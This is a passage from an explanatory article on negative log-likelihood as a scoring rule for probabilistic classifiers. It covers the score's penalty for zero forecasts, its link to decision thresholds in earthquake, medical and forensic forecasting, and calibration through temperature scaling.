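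Suppose a bookmaker pays double the stake on the correct answer to each yes-or-no question. A gambler bets everything each time, splitting the money between yes and no in proportion to their forecast probabilities. If the forecast gave the correct answer a probability of x, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 2x, and the logarithm of that wealth changes by ln 2 minus the log score.

Over 20 questions, classifier A would typically make one mistake and classifier B two. A gambler who started with $1 would finish with $1,029 by following A and $1,574 by following B. If A had given every answer a probability of 1, its single mistake would have left the gambler with no money to bet on later questions.

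A probability of zero is also permanent in Bayesian updating. Updating multiplies the prior probability, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) cites Cromwell's rule, which advises against giving zero probability to anything possible.

The same arithmetic applies to weights on forecasters. Bickel gave 40 students equal weights of 2.5% and updated them after each weekly quiz, using the probability each student had assigned to the correct answer. After six quizzes, the largest weight was slightly above 8% and the smallest was 0.013%. A student who assigned zero probability to a correct answer would have had zero weight from then on, however good their later forecasts were.

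Bickel also enforces the infinite penalty in his grading. Students who assign zero probability to a correct answer must drop the course or fail it, but they may choose in advance a small number to replace any zeros. He argues that students control this risk because nobody has to write a zero.

### Is the score too sensitive near zero?

In 1998 Reinhard Selten objected that the log score makes it an "unforgivable sin" to call an extremely improbable event impossible. He also thought the score too sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. A theory rarely gives good grounds for choosing 10⁻⁵ over 10⁻¹⁰, yet if the event happens, the smaller probability adds 11.5 nats to the penalty. The corresponding difference in the Brier score is about 0.00002.

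Selten called a scoring rule hypersensitive if a forecast can be arbitrarily close to the true probabilities, in ordinary distance, and still have an arbitrarily worse expected score. The log score is hypersensitive. If an event has a true probability of 0.01, every report between 0 and 0.01 is within 0.01 of the truth, but the expected extra penalty grows without limit as the report approaches zero.

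McCutcheon replies that the penalties are manageable for anyone who avoids forecasts of zero. Even an outcome with a forecast probability of one in a trillion carries a penalty of only about 40 bits, or 27.6 nats. He considers the infinite penalty fair, because someone who believed an event impossible would accept any number of bets against it and lose them all. Machete adds that Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating probabilities from counts, also avoids zeros. It gives an event that has not occurred in 98 trials a probability of 1/100 on the next one.

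McCutcheon also argues that hypersensitivity has little effect on average when a forecast has a few large categories and a small leftover one, such as a coin landing on its edge. This holds for the coin. If the true chance of an edge landing is 10⁻⁵, reporting 10⁻¹⁰ increases the expected loss by only about 0.0001 nats per toss. In the earlier example, where the true probability is 0.01, the reported probability would have to fall to about 10⁻⁴⁶ to increase the expected loss by one nat.

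These replies don't fully answer Selten, who was worried about comparing two theories on the data at hand. If the rare outcome occurs once in 1,000 cases, giving it a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 10⁻⁵ raises the NLL by 0.0115, which could decide a close comparison. The penalty is justified if the forecaster had good reason to choose such a small probability, but it is just as large if the choice was arbitrary.

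### Does the score make forecasters too cautious?

Despite the asymmetry, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, because negative log-likelihood is strictly proper. Someone who believes the probability is 0.9 does worse on average by shading the report towards 50% and saying 0.85. Machete stresses that his result is about forecasts that are honest but mistaken, and does not recommend misreporting.

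Doubt about an estimate is not a reason to move it toward 0.5. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.81. For any given report, the expected log score is linear in the true probability, so only the average matters, and the best report is 0.90. That figure already accounts for the forecaster's doubt, so moving it closer to 0.5 would count the doubt twice.

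Risk aversion encourages shading, though usually least under the log score. Bickel compared the three rules by scaling them so that certainty in the correct answer earned one point and an even split earned none. He then calculated the best reports for people with exponential utility, a common model of risk aversion. For a yes-or-no question and a risk tolerance of ten points, the largest reduction in the reported probability was about 0.03 under the log score and larger under the other two rules. With a risk tolerance of one point, reductions reached about 0.20.

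The log score does well in this analysis because the temptation to shade a forecast depends on the gap between the scores for being right and being wrong, and with Bickel's scaling, the log score has the smallest gap for reports between 0.5 and about 0.885. Above about 0.904, its gap is larger than the quadratic rule's, so it loses its advantage for very confident forecasts, where its penalties are most severe. Machete also objects that real preferences need not follow an exponential curve.

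Experiments give mixed results on how people respond. Bickel cites a 1973 study by Jensen and Peterson in which the choice among the three rules made little difference. Larger stakes mattered more and tended to lower the probability people gave to the most likely answer.

In *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*, Palfrey and Wang (2009) paid 48 Princeton students to predict moves that other people had made in a simple two-player game, with a third of the students under each of three scoring rules. The log and quadratic rules produced significantly different distributions of forecasts, although both reward the same honest report. The linear rule, which is improper, produced poorly calibrated forecasts that were closer to 0 and 1.

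The difference between the two proper rules may be due partly to the risk of losing money, as well as to the shape of the penalty. The log payment was 1 + 0.45 ln x dollars, where x was the probability a student assigned to the actual move, so students lost money whenever x was below about 0.11. The quadratic payment could never be negative.

In Bickel's exams, the log score counted towards students' grades. The 1,030 students gave 61,800 probabilities, and for most levels of stated probability, the share of correct answers was close to that probability. Nearly 40% of the probabilities were 0.05 or lower, so the threat of an infinite penalty did not stop students from ruling answers out almost completely. However, competition for grades may have pushed their reports towards 0 and 1 and hidden some caution, and no comparable group took the exams under another scoring rule.

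A neural network has no aversion to risk, so these pressures do not apply to it directly. But the asymmetry can still affect which network a developer chooses, because when two models make equal and opposite errors in probability, selection by NLL favours the underconfident one.

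## Why is it favoured where false confidence is dangerous?

Forecasts do harm mainly through the decisions people base on them. An engineer will probably leave a valve in place if its forecast chance of failing this year is one in a million, but may replace it if the chance is one in a thousand. NLL can be written as a sum of the losses people would suffer by acting on a forecast. It puts far more weight than the Brier score does on decisions where one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other, which is the main argument for using it in safety work.

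### A score as a sum of decision losses

Suppose someone must decide whether to take a precaution against an event. Acting when the event does not happen is a false alarm, and doing nothing when it does is a miss. Only the ratio of the two losses affects the decision, so let the loss be c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss. If the event has probability p, the expected loss is c(1 − p) from acting and (1 − c)p from doing nothing. Acting has the lower expected loss whenever p is greater than c, so c is the probability above which this person should act. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%.

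Now suppose that many people with different thresholds rely on the same forecast q. Those with thresholds below q act, and the rest do nothing. If w(c) is the weight given to people with threshold c, the total loss is

∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, for c from q to 1, if the event happens

∫ c w(c) dc, for c from 0 to q, if it does not

Merkle and Steyvers give the log score's weight as w(c) = 1/[c(1 − c)]. With this weight, the expressions to integrate reduce to 1/c and 1/(1 − c), and the losses are −ln q and −ln(1 − q), as in the log score. A constant weight of 2 gives losses of (1 − q)² and q², as in the Brier score.

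Buja, Stuetzle and Shen derive these weights in full in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (2005). They credit Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989) with the general theorem that essentially every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of this kind. Sources differ by a factor of two, which doesn't affect how forecasts rank. Buja and colleagues use a constant weight of 1, which gives half the Brier score, while *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) doubles the decision losses and halves the weights.

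Accuracy evaluates predictions only at a threshold of 0.5, so it leaves out everyone who should act at a lower or higher probability. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares formulas for combining two probability reports. Given reports of 0.3 and 0.8, averaging produces 0.55 and multiplying the odds produces 0.63. Someone with a threshold of 0.5 would act on either result, but someone with a threshold of 0.6 would act only on the second.

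An inaccurate forecast misleads only the people whose thresholds lie between the forecast q and the true probability p. Each of them loses |c − p| more on average than they would by using the true probability. Adding up these losses with the log score's weights gives

∫ |c − p| / [c(1 − c)] dc, for c between p and q

which equals the KL divergence of the forecast from the truth. The extra NLL of an inaccurate model is therefore the total cost of the bad decisions it would cause, under this particular set of weights.

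*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) describes the log score's weights as uniform on the log-odds scale, ln[c/(1 − c)]. On that scale, the range from one in a million to one in a thousand is about as wide as the range from 3% to 97%. The Brier score's weights are uniform on the ordinary probability scale, where the first range takes up 0.1% of the total and the second 94%.

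The factor 1/[c(1 − c)] can represent higher stakes instead of greater weight. The table gives every threshold equal weight and shows the costs that would then produce each score.

| Threshold | Brier: cost of a miss | Brier: cost of a false alarm | Log: cost of a miss | Log: cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 10 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 100 | 1.01 |
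| 0.001 | 1.998 | 0.002 | 1,000 | 1.001 |

At each threshold, the relative size of the precaution and the loss is the same under both scores. But at a threshold of 0.001, the Brier score represents a very small precaution against an ordinary loss, while the log score represents an ordinary precaution against a disaster, which is closer to the choice faced in much safety work.

### A one-in-a-thousand hazard

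Suppose a hazard has a true probability of 1 in 1,000 and a model puts it at 1 in 1,000,000.

| Forecast | Expected NLL | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (the truth) | 0.0079 | 0.000999 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0138 | 0.001000 |
| Increase | 75% | 0.1% |

A model's false confidence can be expensive. If an accident would cost $10 million and a $1,000 precaution would prevent it, the precaution is worth taking whenever the probability of an accident is above 1 in 10,000. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000 but the model puts it below 1 in 10,000, someone who trusts the model will skip the precaution and lose $10,000 on average instead of spending $1,000.

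The percentages overstate how sensitive the log score is in practice. Almost all the evidence against the model comes from the one case in a thousand where the hazard occurs, so the difference in NLL is also much noisier than the difference in Brier score. If the cases are independent, the Brier score would need about three times as many cases as NLL to separate the two forecasts equally clearly, rather than hundreds of times as many.

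A true probability of 1 in 1,000 is realistic for some serious hazards. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, chose it because it was comparable to estimates of the chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, made in the days before one struck in 2009. They point out that, at this probability, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 0.2%. A seismologist who called the earthquake impossible would have a better expected Brier score than one who put its chance at 0.3%, but an infinitely worse expected log score. They say the choice of score should reflect the task, and warn that overconfidence may put lives at risk when a forecast above some threshold triggers a public alarm.

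### How much do safety-relevant fields use it?

Despite this argument, NLL is not widely used to evaluate classifiers. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). More than half of the classification papers at ICML and FAccT reported accuracy, while AUROC was the most common metric at CHIL. Proper scoring rules, including NLL, appeared in fewer than 15% of papers, and in fewer than 5% at ICML.

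#### Earthquake forecasting

In earthquake forecasting, by contrast, log-likelihood is often the headline figure. *A Prospect of Earthquake Prediction Research* (2013) lists proposals and applications going back to 1995. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) tests models on earthquakes that happen after their developers have submitted them. In its original format, each model states the expected number of earthquakes for every cell of a map. If a cell has a forecast of λ and ω earthquakes occur there, the penalty is

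λ − ω ln λ

plus a term that is the same for every model. CSEP reverses the sign, so higher is better in its own figures. For a forecast of 0.001, an empty cell adds 0.001 to the penalty and a cell with one earthquake adds 6.909.

Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, call this log-likelihood the main evaluation function in CSEP's likelihood tests. They link scores for expected counts to decisions in the same way, with the threshold equal to the cost of a measure such as an evacuation divided by its benefit per earthquake. The CSEP penalty gives a threshold θ a weight of 1/θ, while squared error weights all thresholds equally. Brehmer and colleagues say the thresholds that matter for short-term forecasts of damaging earthquakes are always very small, which favours a CSEP-type penalty.

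They then scored five models' weekly forecasts for 8,993 cells covering Italy, over 5,514 overlapping weeks from 2005 to 2020. A weighted combination of three models had the lowest log-type penalty, at 2.69, and the best single model had 2.71. The order reversed under squared error, with 0.8407 for the single model and 0.8421 for the combination, though both gaps are small.

Seismologists also disagree about the formula. *Forecasting the full distribution of earthquake numbers is fair, robust and better* (2019) objects that the formula assumes earthquake counts follow a Poisson distribution, even when a model has forecast a different one. Brehmer and colleagues reply that the penalty remains valid for comparing forecasts of the average count, whatever the distribution. Both positions can be right, because the formula uses only the average from each forecast.

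Newer experiments can score the full distribution. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) simulates 100,000 possible earthquake records for each month from 2000 to 2023, using only earlier earthquakes to set the model's parameters. It sums the log probabilities given to the observed counts and reports the difference between two models' totals as the information gain. *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (2026) also compares neural networks by log-likelihood, and calculates the gain for each earthquake to find where one model did better.

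#### Medical signals

Medical researchers often report NLL alongside other metrics. Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, trained networks to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in 25-second recordings from a wrist-worn light sensor. They used NLL, AUROC and five measures of calibration to compare methods of estimating uncertainty. NLL was the only proper scoring rule among these metrics, and the best method depended on the metric used.

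The NLL figures also show that the networks' probabilities were poor, even though their AUROC figures show that they ranked recordings fairly well. For the larger of two network designs, a single network had an AUROC of 0.84 and an NLL of 1.169. The best method, which combined several networks and then recalibrated their output, had an AUROC of 0.85 and an NLL of 0.682. About 38% of the test recordings showed atrial fibrillation. Assuming that the paper uses natural logarithms, giving every recording a probability of 38% would have an NLL of 0.663, slightly better than the best method.

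#### Object detection

Robots and self-driving cars use object detectors, which find objects in an image and draw a box around each one. Harakeh and Waslander (2021), in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, found that researchers commonly used mean average precision, which is not a proper score, to evaluate even detectors that estimate uncertainty. They consider NLL and the Brier score satisfactory for evaluating predictions of an object's type, but they found problems with using NLL for the box's position. They tested detectors on general collections of photographs, so their results are only indirect evidence about driving.

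#### Forensic science

Forensic scientists use a form of NLL called the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. For example, an expert comparing two voice recordings can report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the same person spoke in both than if two different people did. The expert leaves the court to judge how likely a match was before this evidence.

To score the ratios, Cllr assumes even odds beforehand. A likelihood ratio of LR then implies a probability of LR/(1 + LR) that the speaker is the same. Taking the log score in bits gives

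Cllr = ½ [ average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs ]

Each type of pair has half the weight in the total, regardless of how many of each the test contains. A system that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1 provides no information and has a Cllr of 1.

Suppose a system gives ratios of 100 and 10 to two same-speaker pairs, and 0.1 and 20 to two different-speaker pairs. The two averages are 0.076 and 2.265, so the Cllr is 1.17. The ratio of 20, which wrongly supports a match, is enough to make the system worse than one that provides no information.

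*Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) describes proper scores for likelihood ratios as mixtures of applications with different thresholds for accepting a match. In each application, the penalty is 1/c for a miss and 1/(1 − c) for a false alarm, the same as for the log score in the table above. A score that covers many thresholds is useful here because an expert's method may inform many cases, and the penalty for a wrong decision can differ between them.

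### Where real costs differ

The log score corresponds to one particular set of costs, which may not match those of any actual decision-maker. Once a forecast has led someone to the wrong decision, a more extreme error does not add to their loss. In the example with the $1,000 precaution, the threshold for acting was 1 in 10,000. Forecasts of 1 in 20,000 and 1 in a trillion both lead the user to skip the precaution, which costs $9,000 more on average than taking it. But the extra NLL is 0.0020 for the first forecast and 0.0197 for the second, nearly ten times as much. This difference matters only to users with thresholds below 1 in 20,000.

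The weights are also symmetric, so a threshold of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.999. A very high threshold suits decisions where a false alarm would be disastrous, such as drastic surgery on a patient who may be healthy. Few precautions against accidents have thresholds that high. The symmetry matters little when a model rarely predicts high probabilities, because an error affects only users whose thresholds lie between the forecast and the true probability.

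Reversing the earlier error shows how far the score can be from real costs. Understating a 1-in-1,000 hazard as 1 in 1,000,000 adds 0.0059 to the expected NLL, about six times the 0.0010 added by overstating a 1-in-1,000,000 hazard as 1 in 1,000. With a $10 million accident, the average losses are $9,000 and $990, a ratio of about nine. With a $900 million accident and the same $1,000 precaution, they are $899,000 and $100, a ratio of nearly 9,000. The NLL figures are the same in both cases because NLL does not depend on the size of the accident.

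In the heart-rhythm study, recalibrating the larger design's combined networks improved their NLL from 0.973 to 0.682, but a device that raised an alarm at the standard 50% probability would miss more patients afterwards. The share of recordings with atrial fibrillation that the networks classified correctly fell from 61% to 46%, while the share for recordings without it rose from 88% to 95%. AUROC barely changed, so a clinic could probably recover many of the missed cases by acting at a lower probability.

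### Scores for known costs

If the threshold is known, one can simply measure the loss at that threshold. Medical researchers often use net benefit, which is

(true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × c/(1 − c)

where N is the number of patients. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients will develop a disease and treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 2%. At that threshold, one missed case is as bad as 49 unnecessary treatments. A model that selects 300 patients for treatment, including 15 of the 20, has a net benefit of 0.015 − 0.285 × 0.0204, or 0.0092. This is as good as finding about nine cases per 1,000 patients without treating anyone unnecessarily. Treating everyone and treating nobody would both have a net benefit of zero.

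Flores and colleagues prove that net benefit equals the share of patients with the disease minus L/(1 − c), where L is the decision loss at threshold c. Net benefit and decision loss therefore rank models identically at that threshold. The log score adds up the same losses over all thresholds, including many that no doctor would use. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers made this criticism of the Brier score in 2017, and it applies to the log score too.

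Flores and colleagues respond by limiting the sum to a plausible range of thresholds, from a to b. They calculate this bounded log loss by moving any forecast outside the range to the nearest end, taking the log score, and subtracting the best score possible within the range. Dividing by the width of the range in log-odds turns the sum into an average.

They tested it on breast cancer risk. Guidelines recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen above a certain risk, but published thresholds include 1.66%, 2% and 3%. They compared four models, two of them built with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They had adjusted one of the XGBoost models to focus on the 2% threshold.

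| Model | NLL | Bounded log loss, 1.66% to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without breast density | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
| Logistic regression with breast density | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
| Standard XGBoost | 0.155 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost adjusted to 2% | 0.193 | 0.0123 |

The adjusted model has the worst NLL but the best score in the range that matters for prescribing tamoxifen, so someone who chose by NLL would have rejected the model most useful for that decision.

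The bounded score is proper but not strictly proper, because it ignores differences outside the chosen range. With these limits, forecasts of 1.6% and one in a million score the same. If the patient develops cancer, the penalty before averaging is only 0.59 in either case. Scoring them the same is reasonable if the patient would not receive the drug under either forecast, but it removes the protection against extreme overconfidence that makes NLL attractive. The difference could matter a great deal if someone later used the model to decide who could skip screening.

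Other scores reduce the weight on irrelevant thresholds without removing it. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes asymmetric weights that reflect what clinicians know about the consequences of each type of error. Buja and colleagues use a flexible family of weights based on the beta distribution, with the log and Brier scores as special cases. They warn that log loss can put so much weight on thresholds at both extremes that a model performs poorly at both. The risk is greatest when the model is too simple to fit the whole range well.

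Buja and colleagues tested this on 724 records from a diabetes dataset. They fitted simple models on 200 random splits of the data using log loss, and on another 200 using weights concentrated around a threshold of 0.9. The second group made significantly less serious errors at a threshold of 0.95, but the improvement was borderline at 0.9 and the results were slightly worse at 0.5.

Concentrating the weight can also make forecasts worse. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one language model to forecast news events, using a different proper scoring rule for each of the five copies. On 965 new questions, the copy trained with weights concentrated near 0.5 had an ECE of 0.095, compared with 0.043 for the copy trained on the log score. Its Brier score was also the worst of the five. Each rule had only one training run,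 so some of the difference may be due to chance.

How common an illness is also affects decisions. Developers often train medical models on data with a higher share of ill patients than a clinic will see. If half the patients in the data were ill but only 1% are ill in the clinic, a forecast of 50% should become 1%, provided the illness looks the same in both groups. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) proposes an adjusted log score that makes this correction and averages the result over a plausible range of disease rates.

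### When nobody knows the threshold

All these alternatives depend on how harmful each kind of error is, which is often unknown. A developer who releases a general risk model may never learn how people use it. In prostate cancer screening, Flores and colleagues point out, patients may agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are, so there is no single correct threshold. A model evaluated at one threshold may work poorly for users who act at another.

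Flores and colleagues recommend a proper scoring rule when users decide about each case separately and their thresholds vary. If a hospital has only ten beds and must choose the ten patients at highest risk, they recommend a ranking metric instead. Their analysis covers only yes-or-no events.

Uncertainty about users' thresholds is a reason to average over many of them, but it does not determine how to weight them. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) finds no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper score to another in general. The case for the log score is strongest when thresholds may differ by factors of ten or more, as they might for a hazard whose damage could range from minor to disastrous. The log score spreads weight evenly over log-odds, so a threshold of 1 in 10,000 has about as much influence as one of 1 in 1,000, whereas constant weights give nearly all the influence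 to thresholds above 1%.

A model with a lower NLL does not guarantee lower losses for every user, because it can still have a higher loss than another model at some thresholds. Plotting each model's loss against the threshold shows where this happens. In the breast cancer study, the adjusted model had the lowest loss at thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, and moderate changes to those limits did not affect the ranking. Its loss rose steeply at higher thresholds, which explains its poor overall NLL.

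## What does one NLL figure say about calibration and accuracy?

A model can have a high NLL because its probabilities are too extreme or not extreme enough, or because it cannot tell the cases apart. The first problem is usually easy to fix, unlike the second, but a single NLL figure does not distinguish between them.

### The two parts of the score

Take a yes-or-no event and collect all the cases that received the same forecast f. Let c be the share of those cases in which the event happened. Their average log score is

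−c ln f − (1 − c) ln(1 − f)

This is also the expected score of a forecaster who believes c and reports f, so it splits into an entropy and a KL divergence, as before:

[ −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c) ] + [ c ln(c/f) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − f)) ]

Averaging over all the forecasts a model makes gives

NLL = refinement error + calibration error

Refinement error is the average entropy of outcomes among cases that share a forecast, and it is zero if such cases always turn out the same way. Calibration error is the average KL divergence between forecasts and frequencies, and it is zero if every forecast matches the frequency of the event. With more than two classes, f and c become lists of probabilities and the argument is the same. *Rethinking Early Stopping* credits Bröcker (2009) with the general version, which covers every proper scoring rule.

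The table shows the split for classifier A from the earlier comparison, which is right 95% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.999. Classifier C is right 89% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.89.

| | Classifier A | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement error | 0.1985 | 0.3465 |
| Calibration error | 0.1478 | 0 |
| **NLL** | **0.3463** | **0.3465** |

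A and C have almost identical NLLs, although A makes fewer than half as many mistakes. Overconfidence accounts for more than 40% of A's NLL, while all of C's comes from uncertainty about the answers.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) splits refinement error into the uncertainty that remains even with full use of the inputs and the information a model loses when it reduces those inputs to a forecast. In the earlier clinic example, the model that gave every patient the same 20% risk had an NLL of 0.500 and no calibration error. About 0.26 of that NLL was unavoidable even with the patients' records, and the other 0.24 came from ignoring the records.

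Suppose we replace each forecast f with another number g. The entropy term stays the same as long as different forecasts remain different, and the KL divergence is smallest when g = c. Refinement error is therefore the lowest NLL that any relabelling of the forecasts could reach, and calibration error is the amount by which the best relabelling would reduce the NLL. *Rethinking Early Stopping* proves this for proper losses and uses it to estimate both parts by recalibrating the model and measuring the NLL before and after. With limited data, a flexible enough relabelling would just memorise the outcomes, so the usual approach is to allow only a very simple adjustment.

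### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling adjusts a classifier with a single number. Before a neural network outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. If zₖ is the logit for class k, temperature scaling divides every logit by T and then converts them to probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over all classes j. Setting T to 1 leaves the probabilities alone. Larger values pull them towards an even split, and smaller ones push them towards certainty. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. With T = 2, they become 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140.

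Guo and colleagues popularised temperature scaling for neural networks. After training and freezing the network, one runs it on a validation set and uses the saved logits and true classes to find the temperature T that gives the lowest NLL. The network then divides its logits by T for every new input.

The search is easy. If β = 1/T and y is the true class, the log score of one case is

−β z_y + ln Σ exp(β zⱼ)

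The first term is linear in β, and the second curves upwards. *VOLTA* (2026) uses this to prove that the validation NLL is convex in β, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. The slope for one case is Σ pⱼzⱼ − z_y. At the best temperature these slopes average zero, so the true class's logit equals, on average, the mean logit under the adjusted probabilities. *Rethinking Early Stopping* finds this point by repeatedly halving an interval, which was faster than four existing implementations and gave equal or lower test loss.

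Dividing all the logits by the same positive number T doesn't change which is largest, so accuracy stays the same. With two classes, it also divides every case's log-odds by T, which leaves the order of the cases, and therefore AUROC, unchanged. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) concludes that refinement stays the same too, so any improvement in expected NLL comes entirely from calibration.

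With three or more classes, temperature scaling can occasionally change which of two cases has the higher confidence. Suppose a model gives one image class probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19, and another 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. It is slightly more confident about the first. At a temperature of T = 2, its confidence falls to 0.47 for the first image and 0.52 for the second, because the first has two other classes with substantial probability and the second has only one.

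### Classifier A, restated

Classifier A's probability of 0.999 corresponds to log-odds of 6.91, and 0.95 corresponds to 2.94, so the temperature that lowers 0.999 to 0.95 is T = 6.91/2.94 = 2.35. If A is also right 95% of the time on the validation set, minimising NLL on that set gives this temperature, because the log score is strictly proper.

Recalibration lowers A's NLL from 0.346 to 0.199. Classifier B is right 90% of the time and already reports 0.90, so its NLL stays at 0.325. B's NLL was slightly lower than A's before recalibration and is now much higher, although neither classifier has changed any of its answers. A's Brier score falls only from 0.050 to 0.048.

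Both NLL comparisons are valid, but for different users. A clinic that buys a product it cannot adjust and acts on the stated probabilities is better off with B, while a developer who has some labelled cases and can adjust the output is better off with A.

### Falling error, rising NLL

In 2017 Guo and colleagues observed a network whose error rate on test images fell late in training while its NLL got worse. *Rethinking Early Stopping* sets out a possible explanation, which is that growing confidence lowers the training loss but makes the network overconfident on new images. Calibration error then rises, even while refinement error may still be falling.

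Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling removed most of the miscalibration in five networks on CIFAR-100. Their ECE ranged from 4.9% to 16.5% before scaling and from 1.0% to 2.3% after it. Guo and colleagues also found that deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, though they did not claim to have shown the cause.

The finding applies less to large models that see each training example only once. According to *Rethinking Early Stopping*, these models are often well calibrated because they have less opportunity to overfit. But developers usually fine-tune such a model for a particular task by training it further on a smaller dataset, often with many passes over the same examples, and the old pattern then tends to return.

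*Switchcraft* (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to help choose which AI model should handle a request. Over 20 training runs, validation loss was lowest after four or five passes through the data, at 0.303 on average, and then rose, but the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, kept improving slightly until it levelled off between the seventh and twelfth passes. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that training language models to follow instructions and please human raters also harms calibration, even when accuracy improves.

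Some newer image models are underconfident, whereas the 2017 models were overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent designs, all underconfident, with three older ones on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt, for example, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer had 81.8% and 0.038. As in 2017, better accuracy came with worse calibration. Temperature scaling cut the two ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively.

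Underconfidence and overconfidence both raise NLL, so the figure does not show which one a model has. The fitted temperature T usually does, with a value above 1 indicating overconfidence and a value below 1 indicating underconfidence.

### Comparing models after recalibration

Comparing models without temperature scaling seems unfair if such a simple adjustment can reverse their ranking. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers should compare log-likelihoods only at each model's best temperature. They called this measure the calibrated log-likelihood and omitted the minus sign, so higher is better in their figures.

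Their clearest example concerns ensembles that average predictions over several altered copies of each image, such as crops or reflections. On ImageNet, this averaging appeared to worsen an ensemble's log-likelihood before temperature scaling but improved it afterwards. Temperature scaling also removed much of the apparent advantage of Bayesian networks, which average over many plausible settings of their parameters. In most cases, ordinary networks matched three of the four Bayesian methods on the larger architectures.

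The temperature T should not be fitted on the cases used for the final score, so Ashukha and colleagues split the test set in half at random, fitted T on each half, and scored the model on the other. They repeated this five times and averaged the results.

Recent work supports their rule. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) compares several training methods that aim to improve calibration. Temperature scaling narrowed the range of their ECEs on the CIFAR image sets from 2.2–6.3 percentage points to 0.5–1.1, so adjusting a single number removed most of the differences in ECE. After scaling, the paper's proposed method still had an NLL about 6% below that of the strongest alternative on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This suggests that the method improves refinement, or at least kinds of calibration that a single temperature cannot correct.

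That second possibility is a weakness of the rule. A model may score badly after temperature scaling only because its miscalibration is too complicated for a single temperature to correct. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) tested dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, measuring how much each reduced a proper score on test data. They chose the Brier score as their main measure because log loss can be infinite, but they also reported log loss.

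The benefit of recalibration depended heavily on the type of model. For image classifiers with several classes, the unadjusted model beat fewer than 20% of the recalibration methods on average. The best method, structured matrix scaling, beat close to 95% of its competitors. It recombines the logits of different classes and uses penalties to constrain its many parameters. For older classifiers on two-class tabular data, the unadjusted model beat about half of its competitors, so recalibration achieved little.

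Berta and colleagues also found methods that improved ECE but worsened the Brier score, so they would have looked better if judged by ECE alone. These methods sort forecasts into bins and give every case in a bin the same probability. This can bring forecasts closer to the observed frequencies, but it discards differences between cases, which increases refinement error.

The same idea applies during training. *Rethinking Early Stopping* keeps the version of a network with the lowest validation NLL after temperature scaling, rather than the lowest before it. In its image experiments, this generally lowered the final test loss. Results on small tabular datasets were noisier and less clear.

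### When the data change

Ashukha and colleagues limited their advice to test data from the same source as the training data. In practice, the two can differ because cameras get dirty, hospitals buy new scanners and patients differ between regions. Researchers call this distribution shift. A temperature fitted before the shift may no longer be right.

Temperature scaling can even make calibration and NLL worse on new data. Suppose a model gives every answer a probability of 0.80 but is right 95% of the time on the validation set. Temperature scaling raises that probability to 0.95. If accuracy then falls to 80% on new data, the original probabilities would have been perfectly calibrated, with an NLL of 0.500, while the adjusted ones have an NLL of 0.640.

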